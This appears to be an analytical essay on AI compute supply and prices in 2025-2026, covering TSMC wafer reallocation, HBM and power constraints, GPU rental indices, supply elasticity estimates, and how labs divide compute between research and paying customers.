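Shifting wafers from phones to AI chips could add a fairly large amount of compute. Phone makers account for about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. With a quarter of those, TSMC could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. In Epoch AI's data, one TPU v7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the Google chips would add 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. Some of these wafers may become available without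 AI chip companies having to outbid phone makers, because high memory prices are making phones more expensive and reducing demand for them.

The extra chips would provide compute about seven months after TSMC reassigns the wafers, allowing a quarter for installation. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

### Packaging and memory

AI chips already use most of the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so little more of either can be diverted from other products, and suppliers have to expand output.

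Packaging capacity has grown quickly. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining logic and memory, was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 for the end of 2026. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and would grow about 1.4-fold in 2026 if the projection is right. The slowdown looks deliberate, because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it can't make, and chip designers can send packaging work to other companies, such as Amkor and Intel.

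Memory is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out and that the bottleneck should last through 2027. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, so making B300s instead of the same number of H200s would take about twice as much HBM.

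Memory makers can convert lines that produce ordinary memory to HBM, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the newest type nearly four times as much. They calculate that a 25 percent fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, but that converting this capacity would yield only 20 to 27 percent more HBM. Their central forecast is a fall of 10 to 15 percent, which they think suppliers have already planned for. Ordinary memory has also become about as profitable as HBM, so AI companies would have to pay more for HBM to make the conversion worthwhile.

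### Data centres and power

Data centre construction times vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, may take four to five years. According to Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid in the United States takes over five years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines.

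The existing grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that data centres could use another 76 gigawatts if they agreed to cut back for about 22 hours a year. In optimistic growth scenarios, this would be enough only for 2026 to 2028. There could also be a shortage of workers. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, employs over 5,000 people, and at the same rate, 100 gigawatts would require about 417,000. The US has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so higher pay could probably attract enough of them for a few years.

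These obstacles haven't stopped growth yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written in early 2026, reports that cloud companies told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. They said they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier.

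### Fabs and lithography machines

Adding machines to an existing fab is the quicker way to expand chip production. Much of the equipment comes from ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The foundry then needs time to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, while Epoch AI estimates four to five years including permits and preparation.

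TSMC usually builds four or five fabs at once but is now building about 20, a pace it has never attempted before, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Zhang reports that TSMC has added another N3 fab in Tainan, which should begin mass production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has also moved up production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027.

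Building more fabs will increase the output of advanced chips only if ASML can supply enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Patel expects the supply of these machines to limit new fabs until at least 2030. If he is right, machines will replace floor space as the bottleneck around 2028, and TSMC's new fabs will compete for them with each other and with memory makers. TSMC does not plan to adopt ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, until 2030.

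### Patel's breakdown of threefold growth

Patel divides the annual growth of AI compute into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new fabs and 1.8 from AI chips taking advanced wafers away from other devices:

$$1.4 \times 1.2 \times 1.8 \approx 3.0.$$

The last factor can't continue indefinitely, since AI can't use more than all of the wafers. Patel expects it to approach its limit by the end of 2027. The other two give

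$$1.4 \times 1.2 \approx 1.7,$$

so the doubling time would rise from about 7.5 months to 16.

**Better chips.** The multiplication works only if 1.4 is the annual growth in computing power per wafer, which nobody publishes directly. One rough check uses power consumption. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the power record has doubled every 10 months. These rates imply that computing power per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year.

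Chip specifications are less encouraging. Nvidia's B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and went on sale a little over two years after the H100, so performance per chip grew 1.5-fold a year. But a B200 contains two large logic dies and an H100 only one, so the gain per wafer was closer to 1.1-fold a year. Both chips use nearly the same TSMC process, and the move to N3 should bring a larger improvement. A factor of 1.4 is therefore plausible as an average, but a bit high for the last generation. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 suggest that performance per dollar, which matters more to a buyer, improved about 1.3-fold a year between the same two generations.

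**New fabs.** TSMC's investment is a very rough check on the factor of 1.2. TSMC spent about \$150 billion over five years, or \$30 billion a year, and plans to spend about \$62 billion in 2026. If fabs lasted only five years, the 2026 budget would replace \$30 billion of old capacity and add \$32 billion to the existing \$150 billion, an increase of about 21 percent. This estimate ignores the rising cost of each new process. Wei expects most of the resulting supply in 2028 and 2029. A larger budget in 2027 could lift the factor above 1.2 late in the decade if ASML delivers the machines.

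**Reallocation.** The factor of 1.8 looks about right for 2025. AI brought in 15 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Patel and Dean estimated its 2025 share at 27 percent (\$30 billion out of \$110 billion). But their estimate attributes all of TSMC's unusually fast growth to AI, and it measures AI's share of revenue rather than wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 wafers to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027, a factor of about 1.4. After that, giving AI all the N3 wafers would add only another 16 percent.

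A reallocation factor of 1.4 would bring total growth to about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Patel's figure of threefold growth is probably a little high for the world as a whole, but his estimate of growth without reallocation seems fairly accurate.

His breakdown also leaves out memory. The reallocation factor assumes that HBM suppliers can equip every additional logic die, which is doubtful before 2028.

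### Why estimates of AI's share differ

An AI share of 60 or 86 percent seems to contradict the finding that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* adds a third kind of figure, the 68 percent of TSMC's revenue that comes from high-performance computing. These estimates count different chips and compare them with different totals:

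| Source and period | What it counts | Share of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | World output of 3 to 5 nm wafers | 12% |
| Chiam and colleagues, 2026 | AI chips, plus the processors and networking chips around them | TSMC's N3 wafers | Just under 60% |
| Chiam and colleagues, 2027 | The same | TSMC's N3 wafers | 86% |
| Market Business News, third quarter of 2026 | All high-performance computing, including uses other than AI | TSMC's total revenue | 68% |

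In 2025, most AI chips came from TSMC's 4 and 5 nm lines, while chips for phones and computers filled its 3 nm line (N3). AI chips' share of N3 jumped when they moved there in 2026, but much of that increase was a shift from one advanced line to another.

AI's use of wafers has also increased. Epoch AI's 12 percent corresponds to about 400,000 wafers in 2025. If phones take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and all non-AI products together take 40 percent of N3 output, that output must be at least 1.1 million wafers, and AI must use at least 650,000 of them. This is 1.6 times the 2025 figure, and it excludes the AI chips that TSMC still makes on its older lines. However, part of the difference comes from the processors and networking chips that Epoch AI leaves out.

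The low figure for 2025 also suggests that reallocation is less limited than 86 percent implies. AI chip designers could go back to the 5 nm lines and outbid other customers there. They would get less computing power from each wafer and would still need HBM, so this might reduce the slowdown but probably wouldn't prevent it.

### What slower production does to the stock

Patel's factors describe how many chips the industry makes each year, and the stock of working chips responds more slowly. Suppose that annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold through 2027 and 1.7-fold afterwards, and that no chips wear out. Starting from the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two thirds of them sold that year, the stock would develop as follows:

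| Year | Sold in the year (million) | Stock at year's end (million) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 140 | 277 | 2.0-fold |
| 2029 | 235 | 512 | 1.9-fold |

This is an illustration, not a forecast by Epoch AI or Patel. The stock would still double in 2028 and nearly double in 2029. AI research would not run out of compute, but the compute growth that has supported it since 2022 would slow.

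The limit on reallocation also changes how supply responds to prices. As long as AI companies can outbid phone makers, they can get more compute within a year by paying more. Once they have nearly all the best wafers, higher prices can increase supply only by leading chipmakers to build new fabs. The one-year elasticity of supply should therefore fall around 2028, even as the fabs started in 2026 begin to open. If AI revenue were still growing very fast then, more of it would go to higher prices rather than more compute, and the investment loop would weaken.

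### Whether buyers can pay for speed

Patel was more optimistic about supply in 2025. He and Dean wrote, "Do not underrate the elasticity of supply". Their argument starts from how little fabs cost compared with what people pay for AI chips. Nvidia used around 20 percent of TSMC's capacity. If a fab lasts five years, that share of TSMC's past investment costs about \$6 billion a year, and Nvidia was on course to earn \$200 billion in revenue from it. Nvidia could easily pay for new fabs itself.

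They make a similar argument about power. Generation is only about 7 percent of the cost of a data centre, while chips are 60 to 70 percent and lose their value in about three years. If a developer pays twice as much for generation, the whole project costs 7 percent more. But each month that the chips sit idle for lack of electricity wastes nearly 2 percent of the project's cost, so the higher price is worth paying if it brings the power four months sooner.

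Turbine makers could use such payments to expand. The three largest expect to earn \$100 billion over five years from about 100 gigawatts of turbines, and they invest about \$5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data centre companies paid double for those turbines, the extra \$100 billion would cover 20 years of investment at that rate.

Epoch AI reports that major customers have since offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV machines. The offers show that Patel and Dean were right about buyers' willingness to pay, but HBM should stay scarce through 2027 even with this funding. A subsidy can persuade a company to start building now, but it can't do much to shorten the time it takes to build.

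Epoch AI argues in its article that compute growth will instead slow as projects get bigger. A laboratory can rent \$30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but spending \$3 billion requires a new data centre, and spending \$300 billion may require new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay later investment decisions. OpenAI's compute was worth over \$15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach \$1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the added delays to push that to around 2035.

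Epoch AI thought this slowdown would probably come soon, but chip sales don't clearly show it so far, perhaps because investors didn't wait for proof of returns at each step. In a later article, Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is already approaching \$1 trillion a year and concludes that any acceleration from here would require dramatic economic changes. The lead-time argument may therefore be right but have predicted the slowdown too early. Epoch AI also concedes that determined builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did with Colossus, and that automated construction might shorten them further. Economic models represent some of these delays as adjustment costs.

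By 2026, Patel himself thought it would be hard to raise any of his three growth factors much. He considered the best-known example of such a prediction failing, a bet that the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich bet that a basket of commodities would become more expensive in the decade before 1990, but he had underestimated how well markets and human ingenuity deal with scarcity. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply is less elastic than that of metals and it has fewer substitutes. He also mentions analysis showing that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

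The comparison with Simon is weaker than it looks, because Simon had ten years for new mines and substitutes to appear. Patel is mainly concerned with the next two years, and few fabs started now will produce much in that time. This difference helps Patel's argument, but his claim about substitutes is less convincing, because better algorithms substitute for compute every year. Patel's two positions also conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 he and Dean were mostly asking what the industry could build by 2030 and beyond, and their case for elastic supply over that period is still good.

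### Why suppliers hold back

Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, thought demand for the company's advanced capacity was about three times what it could supply. TSMC later planned to raise capital spending by about a third, from \$41 billion in 2025 to between \$52 billion and \$56 billion in 2026. Wei told investors that even this increase made him "very nervous". He had spent months asking his customers, and their customers, whether the demand was real, and warned that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

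His caution makes sense for a foundry. Stratechery points out that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, so they don't fall when orders do. If TSMC builds too little, it misses some profit, but most customers have no alternative supplier. If it builds too much, it has to pay for idle fabs and loses pricing power for years. Cloud companies bear much of the cost of underbuilding through lost sales.

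Makers of turbines and other electrical equipment have even more reason to be careful. In the early 2000s, some of them expanded quickly for a boom in electricity demand, and when the boom collapsed, the excess capacity almost bankrupted them. Patel and Dean estimate that, at normal profit margins, factories for this equipment pay off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A customer who wants a factory built sooner has to pay enough for the owner to recover the cost in a few years, or take on the risk directly.

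Stratechery argued that only competition would make TSMC accept more risk. That competition may be starting, since Samsung is going to make some of Tesla's AI chips and Elon Musk's companies plan a fab project called Terafab. In October 2026, when asked about expansion, Wei said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. He also confirmed talks about using Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs any shared factory.

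TSMC's budget for 2026 has since risen to between \$60 billion and \$64 billion. The company may struggle to spend that much, since it spent \$40.6 billion in the first nine months and would have to spend at least \$19 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. Zhang reports that analysts expect \$75 billion on average for 2027, with Goldman Sachs expecting \$85 billion and UBS \$90 billion. TSMC says it is too early to give a figure. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that Wei called his planning for 2027 prudent, mentioning expensive components and weak consumer markets, while AI demand stayed far above supply.

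The companies that buy the chips also face financial limits. CoreWeave's borrowing costs jumped in autumn 2026, and shares in CoreWeave and its rivals Nebius and IREN fell sharply within a month, as Ko reported for the Korean news service Newspim on 21 October. Investors doubted that revenue would grow fast enough to cover the debt. Nebius replied that it had borrowed less than CoreWeave and expected to sell all the capacity it would open in 2027.

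Higher interest rates alone have a modest effect. If a cloud company borrows the price of its chips and repays it over four years, a rise in the interest rate from 8 to 12 percent increases the annual payment by about 9 percent. With demand this strong, customers might well pay the difference. If lenders stopped financing new data centres, the effect would be much worse, because chip orders would fall at once while TSMC was still committed to its fabs. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, warns in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* that any slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers would quickly affect chipmakers, whether the cause was funding costs or laboratories developing new models more slowly. The fabs due to open in 2028 would then add capacity to a falling market, giving suppliers another reason to be cautious in the next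 boom.

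## What compute prices did in 2026

Demand for compute jumped in early 2026, when companies began to use AI agents on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from \$9 billion at the end of 2025 to over \$30 billion in April. A jump like this can show how much of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute. Compute rents fell during the first quarter but rose sharply over the year, though estimates of the rise differ a lot.

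### What the indices measure

Compute has no official price. In July, CF Benchmarks (2026), which calculates reference prices for financial markets, wrote that no transparent reference price for renting an H100 was widely established. Several companies publish competing indices that measure different things.

According to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, the startup Ornn bases its index on the prices that data centres and their customers negotiate in completed deals, adjusted for differences between the deals. Silicon Data instead collects tens of thousands of rental listings and tries to estimate the price at which the marginal deal would close, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to its indices. It tracks the largest cloud companies separately from neoclouds, the smaller firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI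 chips. SemiAnalysis combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with its own surveys of contracts, as described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

The choice of price measure matters even for a single chip in a single week. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged \$2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate, based on only 36 listings, was \$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

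Ornn also has a commercial interest in the market. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn both tracks and brokers chip rentals, and that the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Ornn's first large funding round in June. In October, Andreessen Horowitz published a summary of the year's rents using Ornn's data. The data are worth checking against other indices, although Ornn's commercial interest is no reason to think they are wrong.

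### From the winter dip to November

At the start of 2026, H100 rental prices were at the end of a long decline. They had reached about \$8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's H100 index then fell from \$3.06 in September 2024 to \$2.36 in June 2025. By January 2026, the index was just under \$2.

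Rents kept falling in the first quarter. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which follows Ornn's data through the year, reports that the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23 percent below their January levels. The B200, the newer of the two, then recovered quickly. The investor Tunguz gives Ornn's B200 price as \$2.31 an hour in early March and \$4.95 in late April. If early March was the low point, the 23 percent drop implies a January price of about \$3.

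The price of the H100 was fairly stable until early May, when it climbed too. The price of the H200, an H100 with more memory, jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then rose again into October.

Silicon Data's figures show a similar rise for the H100 but a much smaller one for the B200. According to the Taiwanese news site udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), the H100 had risen from just under \$2 to nearly \$3 by early August, and the B200 from just under \$5 to between \$5.50 and \$5.80. The B200 thus rose less than 20 percent in seven months, whereas Ornn's price had more than doubled in under two. Part of the reason may be that advertised prices follow the market slowly. AWS and the cloud company Runpod raised some of their H100 list prices by 15 and 21 percent between August and October, according to IntuitionLabs, months after rents in completed deals had started rising.

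Press accounts of the Andreessen Horowitz summary disagree about how far rents had risen by late October:

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Some rise, no figure | 9% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| H200 | 160% | 143% |

Asianet Newsable also gives the figures 9 and 143 percent, but as the smallest and largest gaps between actual rents and a straight-line depreciation path, on which a chip loses all its value evenly over six years. The Russian article therefore probably reported these gaps as rent increases. However, the two sets of figures are consistent only if the path starts at a date or price other than January's. If it started at January's prices, a chip whose rent rose by 160 percent would be more than 160 percent above the path, so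 the largest gap could not be 143 percent.

The lower figure for the H100 looks more likely. A rise from just under \$2 in January to \$2.74 in mid-October is about 40 percent, though the two prices come from different indices. More importantly, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled in both accounts.

Rents kept rising in November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" rents for 28 November without naming the index. They are set beside the median advertised rates for the month from AIMultiple:

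| Chip | Implied rent per hour | Median advertised rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | not given | \$1.94 |
| H100 | \$2.95 | \$3.92 |
| H200 | \$6.88 | \$4.61 |
| B200 | \$9.52 | \$7.99 |
| B300 | \$10.85 | \$9.32 |

Some of these differences are hard to explain. For example, the H200 costs 2.3 times as much as the H100 by one measure and 18 percent more by the other. The direction of the market since spring is clear, but the exact level of any one series is not very reliable.

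### Why rents on old chips matter

A new generation of chips normally makes the previous one cheaper to rent. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so if a B200 rents for \$5, an H100 should be worth at most \$2 to customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to fall considerably in 2026 as companies installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming their chips would last six years. The investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of using this assumption to understate depreciation.

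In August, according to Silicon Data, customers were paying nearly \$3 for an H100, about 30 percent more than the roughly \$2.25 that the same computing power cost on B200s. The simplest explanation is that many customers could not get enough B200s, though some may have had software that ran well only on the older H100.

The rise is also larger than it looks, because the older chips should have been losing value. If Silicon Data's H100 index had kept falling as fast as it did between September 2024 and June 2025, it would have been about \$1.60 in August. The actual price was more than 80 percent higher. This comparison probably overstates the gap slightly, since part of the earlier decline was the end of the 2024 price boom.

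Old chips can also gain value because better AI makes them more useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips economically useful. It finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ko quotes Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data centre company Crusoe, as saying that A100s and H100s now rent for more than when they were new because customers earn more from the models running on them. His claim about the H100 is hard to reconcile with the \$8 rents of early 2024, unless he means long contracts that customers signed in 2023. But his explanation is compatible with scarcity, because if suppliers could easily add chips, competition would have pushed rents back towards the cost of providing them, however much customers earned.

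### Contracts and the spot market

The large laboratories get little of their compute on the spot market. Patel points out that they need security for their models and customers' data, and enough chips in one place to use them efficiently. He cites a report that Google pays Elon Musk's SpaceX \$900 million a month for about 110,000 Blackwell chips, a mix of GB200s and GB300s. That is

$$\frac{900{,}000{,}000}{110{,}000 \times 730\ \text{hours}} \approx 11.2$$

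dollars per chip-hour, about twice the spot price when he wrote in July. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's agreement to pay Musk's xAI up to \$15 billion a year works out at no more than \$5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. This ceiling is also about twice the usual H100 rent.

By late November, Google's price was only 18 percent above the implied rent of a B200 and 3 percent above that of a B300. Part of the premium seen in July may therefore have reflected Google's correct forecast of a shortage that raised spot prices only later, rather than the cost of size and security.

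Contract prices also rose earlier than spot prices. IntuitionLabs reports that H100 and H200 contract prices rose roughly 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the first-quarter dip in spot prices. The Decoder reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and started requiring three-year commitments from smaller customers. The dip in spot prices is therefore weak evidence that compute was plentiful that winter.

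Silicon Data (2026) said in April that long contracts were hardly cheaper than hourly rental and sometimes cost more, because buyers wanted certainty. In China, the usual discount for long commitments remained. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* compares a five-year offer of 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in October with 87,000 yuan a month for one year. H200 servers available within about 20 days cost 14 percent more than an earlier five-year offer, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*.

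These contracts matter for future supply because a chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory cares about prices several years from now. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses a claim by John Arnold, a Meta board member, that compute is in backwardation, meaning it costs more now than for later delivery. If he is right, suppliers have little reason to build even when the spot price is very high. Contracts at or above the spot price, like Google's, give them much more reason to build.

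udn notes that customers with older, cheaper contracts will pay the higher prices only when those contracts expire. The delay helps a laboratory's profits but does little for the investment loop, which depends on the price of the next chip.

### Prices of chips and memory

The price of buying chips has risen too, although the evidence is patchier. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices of \$40,555 per H100 in a new eight-chip server and \$30,750 in a refurbished one. The chip's release price was \$34,000, but the server prices include other components, so they do not prove that the chip itself costs more than it did in 2022. Still, refurbished H100 servers have kept their value well, with asking prices at 76 percent of those for new ones.

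The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip that cloud companies also rent out, rose 87 percent from about \$8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to \$16,000 by the time of a report in The New Indian Express. It was \$13,250 earlier in 2026. The newspaper attributes the rise to demand and expensive memory. The founder of CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, expects rental prices in India to rise by 15 to 20 percent over the next 12 to 18 months, partly because of memory costs. His company bought much of its stock before the surge, so it can charge less than a rival that has to buy now.

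Rents seem to have risen faster than the price of the newest data centre chips. Hashrate Index puts a B300 at \$68,035, including its share of the server. At the late November rent of \$10.85 an hour, the owner would earn that back in under nine months if the chip were rented continuously, before paying for power, the building and staff. A new H100 would take about 19 months. This equipment lasts five years or more, so either few owners receive such rents or buying chips has become extremely profitable.

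The incentive to invest in H100s changed during the year. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* estimated in 2024 that a new H100 would beat the stock market as an investment at hourly rents above \$2.85 and lose money below \$1.65. On Silicon Data's figures, January's price was near the bottom of that range, and the first-quarter dip would have taken it below \$1.65. November's price of \$2.95 was just above the top of the range.

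Higher rents encourage cloud companies to order more chips. But if Nvidia and TSMC keep their own prices fairly stable, most of the extra money goes to the current owners of chips rather than to the factories.

### Other explanations for the rise

The memory shortage is the most serious alternative to AI demand as an explanation for higher prices. Expensive memory cannot directly raise the cost of an H100 bought in 2023, but it makes replacements more expensive and delays them, so customers compete for existing chips. The large difference between the H100 and the H200 fits this account, because the two have essentially the same processor and differ mainly in memory. Customers seem to have been shorter of high-memory chips than of computing power. On the demand side, Tunguz argues that the long inputs GPT-5.5 accepts require the memory of a Blackwell chip.

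Contract expiries are a weaker explanation. When an old contract ends, the owner can charge the current price, so average rents keep rising for a while after the spot price has stopped. This could make an index that includes contracts rise late, but it can't explain why the spot price rose. Some old contracts may also not be cheap. The H100 index was about \$3 in September 2024, so a customer who agreed to that price would have been paying close to the market price in August 2026.

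Some buyers may also have reserved chips before they needed them as a precaution against the shortage, which would have made it worse. SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Booking figures alone don't show how much of this was precautionary, and buyers might later release what they don't use. Futures trading is unlikely to have been responsible, because regulators had not yet approved the contracts that the exchanges CME and ICE planned to offer, according to Newcomer.

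The spot market is small enough for a few customers to move it. In China, customers took 384 H200 servers, about 3,000 chips, within roughly a week in October, and Shanghai Metals Market reported that this noticeably tightened supply. The implied H200 rent rose 14.7 percent in the last week of November. S&P Global Energy started publishing daily assessments for four Nvidia chips in December, partly because offers vary so much by provider and terms that buyers struggle to compare them.

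Contract prices and list prices both rose, and Ko reports that the price per megawatt keeps increasing in Nebius's auctions. All three would be unlikely to rise without a real shortage, though a thin market may well have exaggerated the increase in H200 prices.

### What one year reveals about the elasticity of supply

Chipmakers sold more compute in 2026 and the price went up. A supply problem alone would have raised the price but reduced the quantity sold, so demand must have grown faster than supply. These two increases aren't enough to estimate the elasticity of supply, because supply would have grown even at unchanged prices as chips improved and planned factories opened.

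In the supply curve $Q = kP^{\eta}$, $k$ represents this independent growth. If $g_Q$, $g_P$ and $g_k$ are the factors by which quantity, price and $k$ grow, then

$$\eta = \frac{\ln(g_Q/g_k)}{\ln g_P}.$$

Epoch AI's trend gives 2.5 for $g_Q$. The table treats the H100 and B200 rises in Asianet Newsable as alternative measures of the year's price increase. These are rents instead of the prices chipmakers receive, so the results are only illustrative:

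| Growth in supply at unchanged prices, $g_k$ | Elasticity if the price rose 35% | Elasticity if the price rose 120% |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.7-fold | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| 2-fold | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 2.5-fold | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 figures are consistent with both an elasticity of 3, at which three quarters of extra spending buys more compute, and an elasticity of zero, at which none of it does. The row for 1.7-fold growth very likely overstates how much supply responded to the 2026 prices. It matches Patel's estimate of growth from better chips and new fabs alone, which would mean that AI companies obtained all their additional wafers by paying more. But chip designers arranged most of these purchases before rents rose in the spring.

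A shorter period gives a more useful estimate. Ornn's B200 price rose 114 percent in about six weeks. At the 2025 growth rate of about 2 percent a week, the world's stock of compute would have grown by about 13 percent in that time. Even if the price rise had caused all of that growth, the supply elasticity would have been only about 0.17. The true value was probably close to zero, because buyers had ordered those chips long before. The estimate relies on one volatile price that was recovering from a dip. It also assumes that the compute on offer grew with the stock, although long contracts may have taken chips off the market. With those reservations, it supports the view that extra spending buys the industry almost no additional compute within weeks.

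It was too early in 2026 to see how supply would respond to prices over a year. Wafers diverted from phones take about seven months to become AI chips, so even an immediate reaction to April's prices would have added nothing before November. The first deliveries that could reflect the spring's higher rental prices would therefore come mostly in 2027.

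## How scarce compute is divided between research, customers and rival firms

Higher prices barely increase the world's supply of compute within weeks, but AI research can get more in that time by taking it from other uses. If research's share of a fixed stock rises from 10 to 40 percent, it has four times as much compute. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would need about 18 months to provide the same increase. After reaching 40 percent, research could gain at most another factor of 2.5 by reallocation, which would leave no compute for customers.

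Ten percent is a fairly realistic starting point for the share of the world's AI compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research. Together they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and training that year. If Anthropic did the same, the two companies used 8 to 10 percent of the world's total for research and training. They could reach 40 percent by, for example, renting 60 percent of the world's compute and using two thirds of it for research.

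Such an increase would speed up the software loop only temporarily, because improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. It could still matter if it led sooner to AI systems good enough to strengthen the loop.

### What an hour of research costs

A laboratory can use an hour of compute to serve customers, run an experiment or run an AI researcher. If it can rent another chip for \$3 an hour, an extra hour of experiments costs \$3. If it can't find another chip, it has to take the hour from its customers and lose the revenue that hour would have earned.

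A chip-hour used to serve customers usually brings in well above its rent. *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025) describes leaked figures showing that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52 percent at the end of 2024 to 70 percent in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that Anthropic's margin was expected to be 53 percent at the end of 2025. At a margin of 70 percent, a chip-hour that costs \$3 brings in \$10. If rents rise to \$4.50 and laboratories keep the same margin, it brings in \$15. A higher market price therefore makes research more expensive even for a laboratory that already has all its chips, because it gives up more revenue for each chip-hour it spends on research.

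The \$10 is an average, but a lab short of compute would cut its least valuable services first. Most ChatGPT users are on the free version, so giving them less compute would cost OpenAI little revenue at first.

A simple model shows when a laboratory would still move compute to research. Suppose that every doubling of research compute adds the same amount to future profits. An extra chip-hour of research is then worth $v/x$, where $x$ is the number of chips doing research and $v$ measures how valuable the research is. The laboratory gains by moving chips to research until this equals $r$, the revenue from an hour of serving customers. It therefore chooses

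$$x = \frac{v}{r}.$$

For a laboratory with a million chips, 400,000 of them doing research at first, this gives:

| Value of research, $v$ | Revenue per chip-hour, $r$ | Chips doing research |
|---|---|---|
| Initial value | \$10 | 400,000 |
| Unchanged | \$15 | 267,000 |
| 50 percent higher | \$15 | 400,000 |
| Doubled | \$15 | 533,000 |

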